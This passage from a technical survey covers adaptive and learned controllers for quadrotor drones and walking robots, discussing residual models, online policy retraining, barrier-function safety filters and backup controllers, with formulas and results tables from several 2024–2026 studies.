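In *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*, Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026) looked for the lowest gains that would keep a simulated 1-kilogram quadrotor within 0.1 metres of its reference after 20 seconds. The disturbances combined drag, wind and steady oscillations.

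| Disturbance | Multiple of the lowest gains | Final position error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1.0 | 0.116 |
| Moderate | 1.2 | 0.094 |
| Moderate | 1.8 | 0.060 |
| Tripled | 1.0 | 0.351 |
| Tripled | 1.8 | 0.190 |
| Tripled | 2.5 | 0.134 |
| Tripled, with learned correction | 1.0 | 0.028 |

The errors follow the simple formula closely. Tripling the disturbance roughly triples the error, and multiplying the gains by 1.8 roughly divides it by 1.8. By this rule, the quadrotor would need about 3.5 times the lowest gains to stay within 0.1 metres of its reference under the tripled disturbance, but Colombo and colleagues tested only up to 2.5 times. Under the moderate disturbance, multiplying the gains by 1.8 also made the thrust command change about a third faster during the first three seconds. The higher gains would make a real drone somewhat less tolerant of delay.

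The learned correction in the last row is a residual model, a set of Gaussian processes that predicts the disturbing forces and torques so that the controller can subtract them. The software also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction and reduces the correction when it is high. With this correction, the controller met the tolerance at the lowest gains and changed the thrust only slightly faster than it did without it.

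A real drone could not be expected to perform this well. The residual model was trained on the same two levels of disturbance and received the level as an input, which no sensor would supply in flight. The simulation also left out noise in the state estimate, and the motors never reached their limits. Still, the result shows why engineers want adaptation, since the controller does not need high gains to suppress a mismatch that software can predict.

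### Recognising a drone from its last 0.2 seconds

*A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* describes a network that adapts without changing its weights. Zhang and colleagues trained it in two phases:

1. In simulation, they gave an encoder network 34 numbers that describe the drone, including its mass, arm length, inertia, propeller constants and payload. The encoder compressed these into eight numbers, z, and the policy learned to choose motor speeds from z and the current state.
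2. A real drone does not know the 34 numbers. They therefore trained another network to estimate z from the last 100 pairs of states and commands, by minimising ‖z − ẑ‖².

At 500 commands a second, 100 pairs cover 0.2 seconds. The eight numbers are called a latent estimate because they have no fixed physical meaning. When the researchers hung a weight on a flying drone, several numbers jumped and settled at new values, while two barely changed on average.

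The policy trained on drones from 226 to 950 grams, a far wider range than in the racing experiments. Zhang and colleagues tied the parameters to the arm length l, with mass growing roughly as l³, inertia as l⁵ and drag as l², and then added up to 20% random variation to each. Varying each parameter independently would have produced many impossible drones, such as tiny ones with huge motors.

In simulation, the researchers counted a flight as successful if the drone stayed within 2 metres of its reference. A conventional controller tuned for an average drone succeeded in 22 of 100 trials, four conventional adaptive controllers in 62 to 77, and the learned controller in all 100. The adaptive controller based on INDI tracked more accurately in the flights it completed, with an average error of 0.06 metres against the learned controller's 0.15. But its average leaves out the hardest drones because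 it covers only successful flights. The researchers had also replaced the motor-speed measurements that INDI normally uses with estimates.

When tested on a range of drones 16 times as wide as in training, the learned controller still succeeded in 95% of trials. A single network that also did the position controller's work succeeded in only 28%. Keeping a conventional layer, in this case the position controller, helped, as it did with the hybrid controllers discussed earlier.

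Zhang and colleagues then flew the same network on two real drones, weighing 267 and 985 grams. The baseline was a proportional-derivative controller that used each drone's measured parameters and that they had tuned in flight. Both low-level controllers received commands from the same position controller. The drones flew a circle of 1 metre radius at no more than about 1.6 m/s, except in the thrust test, where they took off and hovered. The table gives the average position error in metres:

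| Test | Small drone, tuned baseline | Small drone, adaptive | Large drone, tuned baseline | Large drone, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| Wind up to 3.5 m/s | 0.175 | 0.130 | 0.072 | 0.076 |
| Off-centre payload | 0.260 | 0.130 | 0.404 | 0.167 |
| One motor at 80% thrust | 0.470 | 0.325 | Pilot had to intervene | 0.572 |

Adaptation cut the error by at least half when the small drone carried a 30-gram payload and the large one carried 200 grams. It also kept the large drone in the air with a weak motor, but it reduced accuracy somewhat under normal conditions. In wind it helped only the small drone, perhaps because training had not included constantly changing disturbances.

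Each test consisted of three low-speed flights, and the baseline could not adapt at the motor level. The researchers tested the stronger adaptive controllers only in simulation. Training kept the motors' time constant at 0.01 seconds, so the tests do not show whether the network could recognise a drone with much slower motors, the kind of change that reduced performance most in Kunapuli and colleagues' comparison.

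### Learning a new policy during the flight

A latent estimate can only select among behaviours the policy has already learned. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, retrain the policy itself while the drone flies. Swift's developers had also fitted residual models to real flights, but they did so once, before the races. Here the cycle repeats about every 9 seconds:

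1. The drone flies with its present policy, which outputs thrust and body rates 50 times a second, and the software records what happens.
2. A small network learns the difference between the recorded motion and the prediction of a simple physical model. This takes about 3 seconds.
3. The software simulates short flights with the corrected model, starting from states the drone has just been in, and improves the policy by following the gradient of the reward. This takes about 6 seconds.
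4. The drone receives the new policy.

The corrected model is

v̇ = c R e₃ − g e₃ + a_res

where v is the drone's velocity, c the commanded thrust per kilogram, R e₃ the direction in which the propellers push, and a_res the learned missing acceleration. A similar learned term corrects the body rates. The short simulations and real starting states matter because an error in the model grows with every simulated step, and a policy trained over long simulated flights could learn to exploit it.

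Ren and colleagues tested the method on the figure-eight with a 192-gram drone. They added a 60-gram payload, which raised its mass by 31%, clipped the tips of its propellers, or did both. With this payload, the simple controller with a position gain of 10 and no integral term would hover about 31 centimetres too low. In all three cases, the tracking error rose sharply, then dropped steeply after one update. The drone then flew faster with each new policy, though never as fast as before the changes.

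### Slowing down or speeding up the reference

The same software also changes how fast the drone has to fly. The path keeps its shape, but a factor α stretches or compresses its timing:

p_ref(t; α) = p₀(t/α)

Here p₀ is the original reference. Halving α doubles every speed on the path and quadruples every acceleration. After each flight, the software estimates how the tracking error would have changed with a slightly different α, and adjusts α to reduce

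λ₁ α + λ₂ Σ Ψ(E_k − E_limit)

E_k is the predicted error at step k. The function Ψ is close to zero while the error is well below the limit and rises steadily once the error exceeds it. The first term therefore shortens the schedule while the drone tracks well, and the second term lengthens it when a gust or a payload raises the error. This adjustment addresses the weakness of fixed timing in Song and colleagues' races.

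The drone started with a cautious policy and raised its peak speed on a straight back-and-forth course from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flight. If the path is unchanged, that increase in speed requires about 13 times the acceleration. On a figure-eight, the drone raised its peak speed from 2.2 to 7.2 m/s. It also cut the time for an inspection route past three landmarks from 12 seconds to 7 while flying in wind from a fan.

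In simulations with a 5 m/s wind, one update of the residual model cut the average tracking error from 0.23 to 0.06 metres. The software then used this margin to fly faster, and after ten updates the drone reached 6.8 m/s with an error of 0.29 metres. Without a residual model, it reached only 4.7 m/s, with an error of 0.25 metres. So the adjustable timing kept the error within the 0.35-metre limit in both cases, and the better model let the drone fly faster.

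This drone was less accurate after adapting than before, because the method uses better predictions to fly faster until the error is close to the permitted limit. An operator who values a safety margin more than speed would have to set a lower limit. The limit is also enforced only by a soft penalty, so a sudden disturbance can still push the error past it.

The real flights took place under favourable conditions. A motion-capture system supplied the state estimate 100 times a second, and a workstation with a powerful graphics card did the learning and sent the commands. The software changed only the timing of fixed paths and did not account for obstacles. Ren and colleagues give no crash rate, and they say the method assumes accurate, prompt state estimation, which may not hold in aggressive flight.

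The top speed also depended on the command interface, which limited body rates to 6 radians per second, and the policy reached this limit in both courses. Its best figure-eight took 2.60 seconds, compared with a theoretical minimum of 2.24 seconds within the interface's limits and 2.02 seconds with only the rotors' limits. The drone therefore did not learn to fly at the limits of its motors, where the earlier direct-command policies had the most trouble.

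### Changes too fast for the estimator

Suppose an estimator follows the true mismatch d with a time constant T, and the controller subtracts the estimate d̂ from its command:

dd̂/dt = (d − d̂) / T

After a sudden change, 37% of the mismatch is still uncorrected after time T and 5% after 3T. If the mismatch oscillates at angular frequency ω, the uncorrected share is

ωT / √(1 + (ωT)²)

With T = 0.2 seconds, 24% of a gust remains if it swings back and forth every five seconds, but 78% remains if it does so every second. The controller has to rely on ordinary feedback for faster changes.

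The 0.2-second window in Zhang and colleagues' network has a similar effect. A tenth of a second after a payload attaches, half of the recorded motion still describes the drone without it. At a racing speed of 15 m/s, a drone covers 3 metres in 0.2 seconds. Each update in Ren and colleagues' system takes 9 seconds, which is more than three laps of the fast figure-eight, and the old policy has to keep the drone flying until the new one is ready. This kind of learning suits slow changes, such as a draining battery, much better than sudden ones, such as a propeller breaking in a turn.

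Estimating faster has its own cost, because the correction is another feedback loop. For the simple controller, substituting a = u + d into the estimator and integrating gives

d̂ = (ė + K_d e + K_p ∫e dt) / T

The estimator thus adds an integral term and raises the other two gains. With T = 0.2 seconds, the effective K_p rises from 10 to 40 and the effective K_d from 6 to 11. If the software compares late measurements with its current commands, the delay that the loop can tolerate falls from 0.21 seconds to about 0.11. A smaller T reduces this tolerance further. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that high adaptation gains can make conventional adaptive controllers sensitive to dynamics missing from their model.

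An adaptive controller can also learn from a false signal. If a drifting position estimate makes the drone appear to accelerate sideways, a residual model may model this motion as wind, and correcting for it pushes the drone off its path. Colombo and colleagues reduce uncertain corrections, but this helps only if the model detects that the data are unusual, and a steady bias can look like ordinary data.

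### Demands beyond the motors

Even a perfect model cannot increase the motors' maximum force. Ren and colleagues capped the commanded thrust per unit mass at 25 m/s², which leaves 23 m/s² for a level turn after supporting the drone's weight. If the maximum force stays the same and a payload raises the mass by 31%, the thrust per unit mass falls to 19 m/s² and the turning acceleration to 16.3 m/s². This lowers the highest possible speed on the same curve by 16%. The only remedy is to start replanning or slowing the reference trajectory before the turn.

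Slowing the reference does not help a hovering drone, which always needs thrust equal to its weight, or a drone that has started braking too late. Origer and colleagues' motor-limit tracker would also be too late to help in a landing. Retraining a policy on failures found by searching in simulation, as Shi and colleagues did with their walking robot, can prepare it for such moments, but only for those the search found.

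## Can a safety filter or backup controller catch a failing controller?

Engineers can also leave a controller unchanged and add software that steps in before an accident. A safety filter changes a command only when it would take the robot out of a set of safe states, while a backup controller takes over completely. Neither has to identify why the main controller is failing. But both need enough motor force to act, a good state estimate and usually a model of the robot, and a fault in any of these may have caused the failure.

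### How a barrier function limits the command

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. The filter lets h fall, but only at a limited rate:

ḣ ≥ −α h

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. If the robot starts in the safe set and always obeys this rule, h never falls below h(0) e^(−αt), so the robot can approach the boundary but cannot cross it.

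For a vehicle driving towards a wall, let h be its distance from a boundary line in front of the wall, and v its commanded speed towards that line. Since ḣ = −v, the rule becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second, the vehicle may drive at up to 2 m/s at 1 metre from the line, and up to 0.2 m/s at 10 centimetres. If the main controller commands 1.5 m/s at 1 metre, the filter passes the command on unchanged. The filter cuts the same command to 1 m/s at half a metre.

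With more than one direction of movement, the filter chooses the permitted command u that is nearest to the controller's command u_nom:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to a · u ≥ b

The vector a contains the effect of each part of the command on h, and b is the smallest value of a · u that satisfies the barrier rule. If u_nom breaks the rule, the solution is

u = u_nom + a (b − a · u_nom) / ‖a‖²

For a round obstacle, a safety filter adds just enough push directly away from the obstacle's centre to keep the robot safe. With several obstacles and motor limits, it solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the safe command closest to the controller's own.

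### A drift the filter does not know about

Suppose wind carries the vehicle towards the wall at 0.5 m/s and the filter's model does not include it. The main controller keeps asking for more speed, so the filter holds the command at v = 2h. According to the model, ḣ is exactly −2h and the vehicle obeys the rule. In reality,

ḣ = −2h − 0.5

and the vehicle tends to h = −0.25, a point 0.25 metres past the boundary. If it starts 1 metre away, it crosses the line after 0.8 seconds, still moving at 0.5 m/s. Once it is past the line, the filter commands it to reverse, but only at a speed of 2 metres per second for each metre of intrusion. At 0.25 metres, this reverse speed equals the drift, and the vehicle comes to rest there.

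Engineers can repair the rule if they know that the drift never exceeds some value D. They then require

v ≤ αh − D

With D = 0.5 m/s, the real vehicle obeys the original rule even in the worst wind and stays on the safe side of the line. But it stops 0.25 metres short of the line in calm air, and half a metre short if the wind blows away from the wall at 0.5 m/s. In calm air, the vehicle loses D/α of space on each side of a passage. If its centre had 1 metre of free width, that would shrink to half a metre, and a drift bound of 1 m/s would leave none.

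A larger α reduces the lost space but requires stronger brakes. A vehicle that follows the speed limit v = αh must decelerate at α²h. One metre from the line, this is 4 m/s² for α = 2 and 16 m/s² for α = 4.

### Simplified models in fast flight

Filters for drones often treat the drone as a point that accelerates exactly as commanded. Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2026), in *FastBridge*, examined what happens when it does not. They took their obstacles from a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real scene, which represents surfaces as thousands of small ellipsoids. Their barrier function is positive when the drone's present straight-line course misses an ellipsoid, so it depends on velocity as well as position. If e_a is the difference between the real and the commanded acceleration, then

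ḣ_real = ḣ_model + ∇_v h · e_a

where ∇_v h measures how h changes with each component of velocity. The last term has the same effect as the drift in the wall example. If it is negative enough, the drone breaks the barrier rule although the filter's command satisfies it.

In simulation, the acceleration error was small below 1 m/s and grew rapidly with speed. With the simplified filter, the drone avoided collisions but flew with almost no clearance, so any further error could have caused one. Tscholl and colleagues then applied the barrier rule to the full equations of the drone's motion, including its rotation. This removed the acceleration error and left more clearance as speed increased. But the simulated drone followed the same equations as the filter, so the error would not be zero on a real drone whose thrust is not known exactly.

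They also compared their filter in simulation with an earlier one that uses only the distance to each obstacle. Both filters prevented collisions at every speed, but above 3.4 m/s only the new one let the drone finish the route. A filter can therefore prevent collisions and still stop a drone from completing its task.

### When no command satisfies the rule

A command to a drone changes its acceleration, not its speed. For a barrier that depends only on position, engineers therefore extend the rule to the second derivative of h:

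ḧ + (α₁ + α₂) ḣ + α₁α₂ h ≥ 0

With α₁ = α₂ = 2 per second, an unmodelled acceleration of 1 m/s² towards a wall again carries the vehicle 0.25 metres too far. The vehicle can also cross the boundary if its available acceleration is limited. If it approaches at 1 m/s, the filter starts braking 1 metre from the boundary, gently at first and then harder, up to 0.74 m/s². If the vehicle can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it passes the boundary by about 8 centimetres. Full braking from the start would have stopped it exactly at the boundary, but the filter applies it too late.

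Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments under Acceleration Limits*, tested this in an idealised simulation of a drone flying past three round obstacles at constant height. The filter used the same values of α₁ and α₂. With acceleration limited to 0.75 m/s² along each axis, it found a valid command at every step and the drone kept the required distance. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², no valid command existed at 352 of about 2,200 steps, and the drone came 1.415 metres closer to an obstacle than allowed. The required distance included a safety margin of 0.45 metres, so a real drone would have hit the obstacle.

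With no filter, the drone came 1.421 metres too close, almost the same as in the failed run with the filter. The likely reason is that when no valid command existed, the software fell back on the tracking controller's command, capped at the acceleration limit, and that controller was following a reference path through the obstacles. Among the six runs that differed only in the acceleration limit, the failed one also had the smallest tracking error, 0.397 metres compared with 0.747 or more, because the drone didn't detour around the obstacles. Rahmadiansah also warns that the successful runs, which had only about a millimetre to spare, leave little margin for sensor errors or delay.

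A better fallback is a manoeuvre that the drone can always carry out. *FastBridge* uses one that levels the drone, slows it down and brings it to a hover, with commands small enough for all four rotors to deliver. At each step, the software simulates this manoeuvre from the current state and permits only commands that keep its path clear of every obstacle. If the optimiser finds no such command, the drone carries out the manoeuvre. Tscholl and colleagues prove that this method keeps the drone safe as long as the simulated manoeuvre stays clear of obstacles and settles into a hover with some margin.

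Tscholl and colleagues tested this version on a 0.46-kilogram drone, using a motion-capture system. All four flights ended without a collision, and the smallest clearance was 0.167 metres. But at 2.8% of the control steps, the simulated manoeuvre from the drone's current state no longer met the conditions of the proof. They attribute this to a command delay of about 80 milliseconds, errors in the thrust model and motor lag. Padding around the obstacles compensated for these effects, as the margin D/α does in the wall example. They leave sustained fast flight with this filter to future work.

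### An adaptive controller against an adaptive filter

Adapting the controller may help when model error makes a safety filter fail, but it can also conflict with the filter. Near an obstacle, the filter pushes the robot away from its reference. An adaptive controller treats this deviation as a tracking error and changes its gains to bring the robot back.

Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties*, simulated a quadrotor that had to fly around a sphere. The controller and filter started with a wrong model of how the drone moves and how strongly its commands affect it. With a conventional filter, the drone hit the sphere. Two filters that adapted to the model error kept it safe, but its path oscillated. Autenrieb and colleagues attribute the oscillation to the controller and filter adapting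 at the same time, the controller to track the reference and the filter to keep the drone away from the sphere.

One proposal is to filter the reference command before the controller receives it. The controller then tries to follow a path that already avoids the obstacle, so its corrections no longer oppose the filter's. Because a drone may still stray from this path, the method adds a safety margin that shrinks with the tracking error. In simulation, the drone flew a smoother path around a spherical obstacle, but the comparison covered only that obstacle and one set of model errors. Some margin also remains even with perfect tracking, because part of it depends on how wrong the controller's gains could still be, multiplied by the size of the drone's state and of the reference command.

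Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, keep the filter after the controller and hide its interventions from the learner. In simplified form, the tracking error of their simulated aircraft obeys

ė = −K e + w + Δ − f

where Δ is the model error, w the learned correction and f the part of the command that the filter removed. The learner should find w = −Δ. But if it receives only e, it cannot tell f from a model error, and the correction that makes e vanish is w = f − Δ. The learner would put back exactly what the filter had taken away.

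Raguse and colleagues therefore compute a second error that includes the filter's action but no model error:

ė_m = −K e_m − f

They train the learner on the difference z = e − e_m, which obeys

ż = −K z + w + Δ

The filter's action f has cancelled out. The software can calculate f because it knows the command before and after filtering.

Raguse and colleagues tested this in one simulated flight in which the filter had to keep roll and pitch within 30 degrees. A conventional controller without a filter exceeded the roll limit. With the learned correction and the filter, the aircraft followed its commands except at two points where they were unsafe. Without the hiding step, the learned parameters grew to their permitted bound, which could make the aircraft less stable.

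A filter with a disturbance observer also needs less margin than one that must allow for the whole model error, because the observer estimates that error in flight. After an initial period, the estimate is wrong by at most the error's fastest rate of change divided by the observer's speed, λ. In the wall example, suppose the drift changes by no more than 0.5 m/s each second and λ is 10 per second. The estimate is then wrong by at most 0.05 m/s, and the margin falls from 25 to 2.5 centimetres. A gust that builds up to 0.5 m/s in a tenth of a second changes ten times as fast, so engineers who must allow for such gusts need the full 25 centimetres again.

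### Corrections learned in real wind

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, tested learned corrections to a safety filter on a real 38-gram drone. The drone was commanded to fly a circle of 0.8 metres radius, but the filter had to keep it at least 1 metre from the centre, so the filter had to correct its path throughout the flight. A fan blew an 18 kilometre-per-hour wind across part of the route. The filter modelled the drone as a point that accelerates exactly as commanded, and a learned residual model predicted the difference between that simple model and the drone's real motion.

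The researchers trained one version of this model during the flight, on the latest 10 seconds of data. They trained the other beforehand, on 350 seconds of flight. They also tested two adaptive filters that assume a fixed form for the disturbance. The table gives averages over ten trials for the parts of the circle where the wind had most effect:

| Filter | Time inside the forbidden zone | Deepest intrusion, approximate |
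|---|---|---|
| No correction, no wind | 0% | None |
| No correction | 31.1% | 19 cm |
| Adaptive, fixed form | 45.4 to 47.2% | 12 cm |
| Learned during the flight | 35.3% | 33 cm |
| Learned beforehand | 15.9% | 13 cm |

None of the filters kept the drone out of the zone in the wind. Learning beforehand halved the time inside it, while learning during the flight made both the time and the deepest intrusion worse than with no correction. Pan and colleagues explain that the model first needs data and stress that its performance improved later. After the first minute, the drone with the filter that learned during the flight was on average 4.3 centimetres from the boundary, compared with 8.3 without a correction. But that average counts distances on both sides of the boundary, so a smaller value shows more accurate control, not necessarily more safety.

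The timing also made learning difficult. At the drone's planned speed, a lap took about 12.6 seconds and each windy stretch about 1.6 seconds. By the time the drone returned to a stretch, the data from its previous visit were more than 10 seconds old and no longer available for training. The software kept a few earlier networks, which may have preserved some of what the drone had learned. A filter has to work the first time a robot meets a hazard, when a model that learns in flight has the least data.

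### Switching when the surroundings look unfamiliar

A backup controller avoids some of these problems because it does not have to correct the main controller's commands. It needs a signal to take over, however. Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, used unfamiliarity as that signal in simulated flights through caves:

1. The main controller samples 1,024 short command sequences from a learned distribution, simulates them and combines the best. It is fast, but it depends on training in similar surroundings.
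2. The backup plans a complete obstacle-free route and follows it with a conventional feedback controller. It is slow, but it requires no training.
3. A neural network compresses the shape of the surroundings into a list of numbers, and a statistical model estimates how likely such numbers are in the training environment. If they are too unlikely, the backup takes over.

Ward and colleagues trained the system in one environment of each size and tested it there and in an unfamiliar one, with 100 pairs of start and goal positions in each. The times are averages over successful flights:

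| Environment | Main controller only | Backup only | With switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, familiar | 100%, 36 s | 100%, 40 s | 99%, 39 s |
| Small, unfamiliar | 71%, 28 s | 94%, 60 s | 92%, 51 s |
| Large, familiar | 88%, 43 s | 93%, 145 s | 92%, 46 s |
| Large, unfamiliar | 76%, 38 s | 86%, 133 s | 84%, 51 s |

Switching clearly helped in the small unfamiliar environment, where it raised the success rate from 71 to 92%. In the large environments, its success rate was within two percentage points of the backup's, and it took far less time than the backup. A gain from 76 to 84% over 100 flights could be partly due to chance. The backup was safer, but it still failed in 14% of flights in the large unfamiliar environment.

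Another result weakens the case for switching. Ward and colleagues also tested the sampling method without the learned distribution. In the small unfamiliar environment, it succeeded in 93% of flights and took 37 seconds, so it was as reliable as the switching system and faster. In the large unfamiliar environment, its success rate was lower, at 78%. Some of the weakness that switching corrected there came from the learned component.

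These simulations also had an accurate model of the drone. A sensor can detect unfamiliar surroundings, but a payload or a weak motor may leave each measured position and velocity looking normal. To detect either problem, software has to compare the robot's actual motion with the motion its commands should have produced.

### Recovery policies for legged robots

Walking robots cannot stop and hover, so their backup has to keep them balanced while it avoids the hazard. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe such a system for a fast quadruped in *Agile But Safe*. An agile policy moves the robot quickly towards its goal, and a separate network estimates whether the robot will get there without a collision if that policy stays in control. When the estimate indicates danger, the software uses the same network to search for a safer combination of forward, sideways and turning speed. A recovery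 policy then controls the robot at those speeds until the agile policy can safely resume.

This test is more direct than one for unfamiliarity, which may flag a harmless place or miss the danger of high speed in a familiar one. But the network learns its estimates from simulated runs of the agile policy. If the real robot brakes less well than the simulated one, the estimates will be too optimistic when the robot needs more room.

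Balance leaves very little time for a switch. In the upside-down pendulum model of a trotting robot, a body moving sideways at speed v, at a distance x from its line of support, comes to rest over its new foothold only if the robot places its feet at

x + v √(H/g)

from the old line. This distance grows exponentially while the robot waits. Take a body 0.6 metres above the ground that a push sets moving at 0.2 m/s. If the robot needs 0.4 seconds to move its feet, it must step 25 centimetres to the side. If the backup takes over 0.1 seconds late, the necessary step is 37 centimetres, and after 0.2 seconds it is 56, which may be beyond the reach of its legs.

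### Late switches and false alarms

For a drone, the cost of a late switch grows with speed. If detection and handover take t seconds and the backup brakes at a, the drone needs a free distance of

v t + v² / 2a

A drone flying at 5 m/s needs 3.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. Ward and colleagues' network receives a 6-metre-wide cube of the drone's surroundings, which extends 3 metres ahead if the drone is at its centre. To stop within 3 metres after the same delay, the drone would have to brake at 6.25 m/s².

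A more sensitive detector switches to the backup earlier but raises more false alarms. If software checks the state 20 times a second and 1% of checks wrongly signal danger, it raises a false alarm about every five seconds. Requiring three signals in a row removes many of these, but fewer than it would if the errors were independent, because a misleading view usually lasts for several checks. The requirement also adds a tenth of a second of delay, or half a metre of travel at 5 m/s. In Ward and colleagues' large familiar environment, the backup took more than three times as long as the main controller, so frequent false alarms would remove most of the benefit of a fast controller.

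A false alarm can also be dangerous, because the backup may have to take over in a state it would never have entered by itself. Ward and colleagues give this as one possible reason why switching was slightly less reliable than using the backup alone, since their system often switched close to obstacles or in states difficult to control. The other possible reason is that the detector sometimes misjudged whether a state was familiar.

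A backup controller cannot prevent a crash if it takes over too late. A drone flying at 5 m/s towards a wall 2 metres away will hit it if it can brake at only 5 m/s² and has no room to turn, because it needs 2.5 metres to stop. A check of distance alone would classify the drone as safe because it is still outside the obstacle. *FastBridge* simulates a backup manoeuvre to test whether the drone can still stop, not just whether it has already come too close. This test has to begin while the drone can still avoid a crash, and it is only as accurate as the model of the drone's braking.

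Once a walking robot can no longer avoid a fall, a backup controller can only limit the damage. *SafeFall*, by Meng and colleagues, predicts when a humanoid has reached this point and then hands control to a policy trained to protect the robot's most vulnerable parts.
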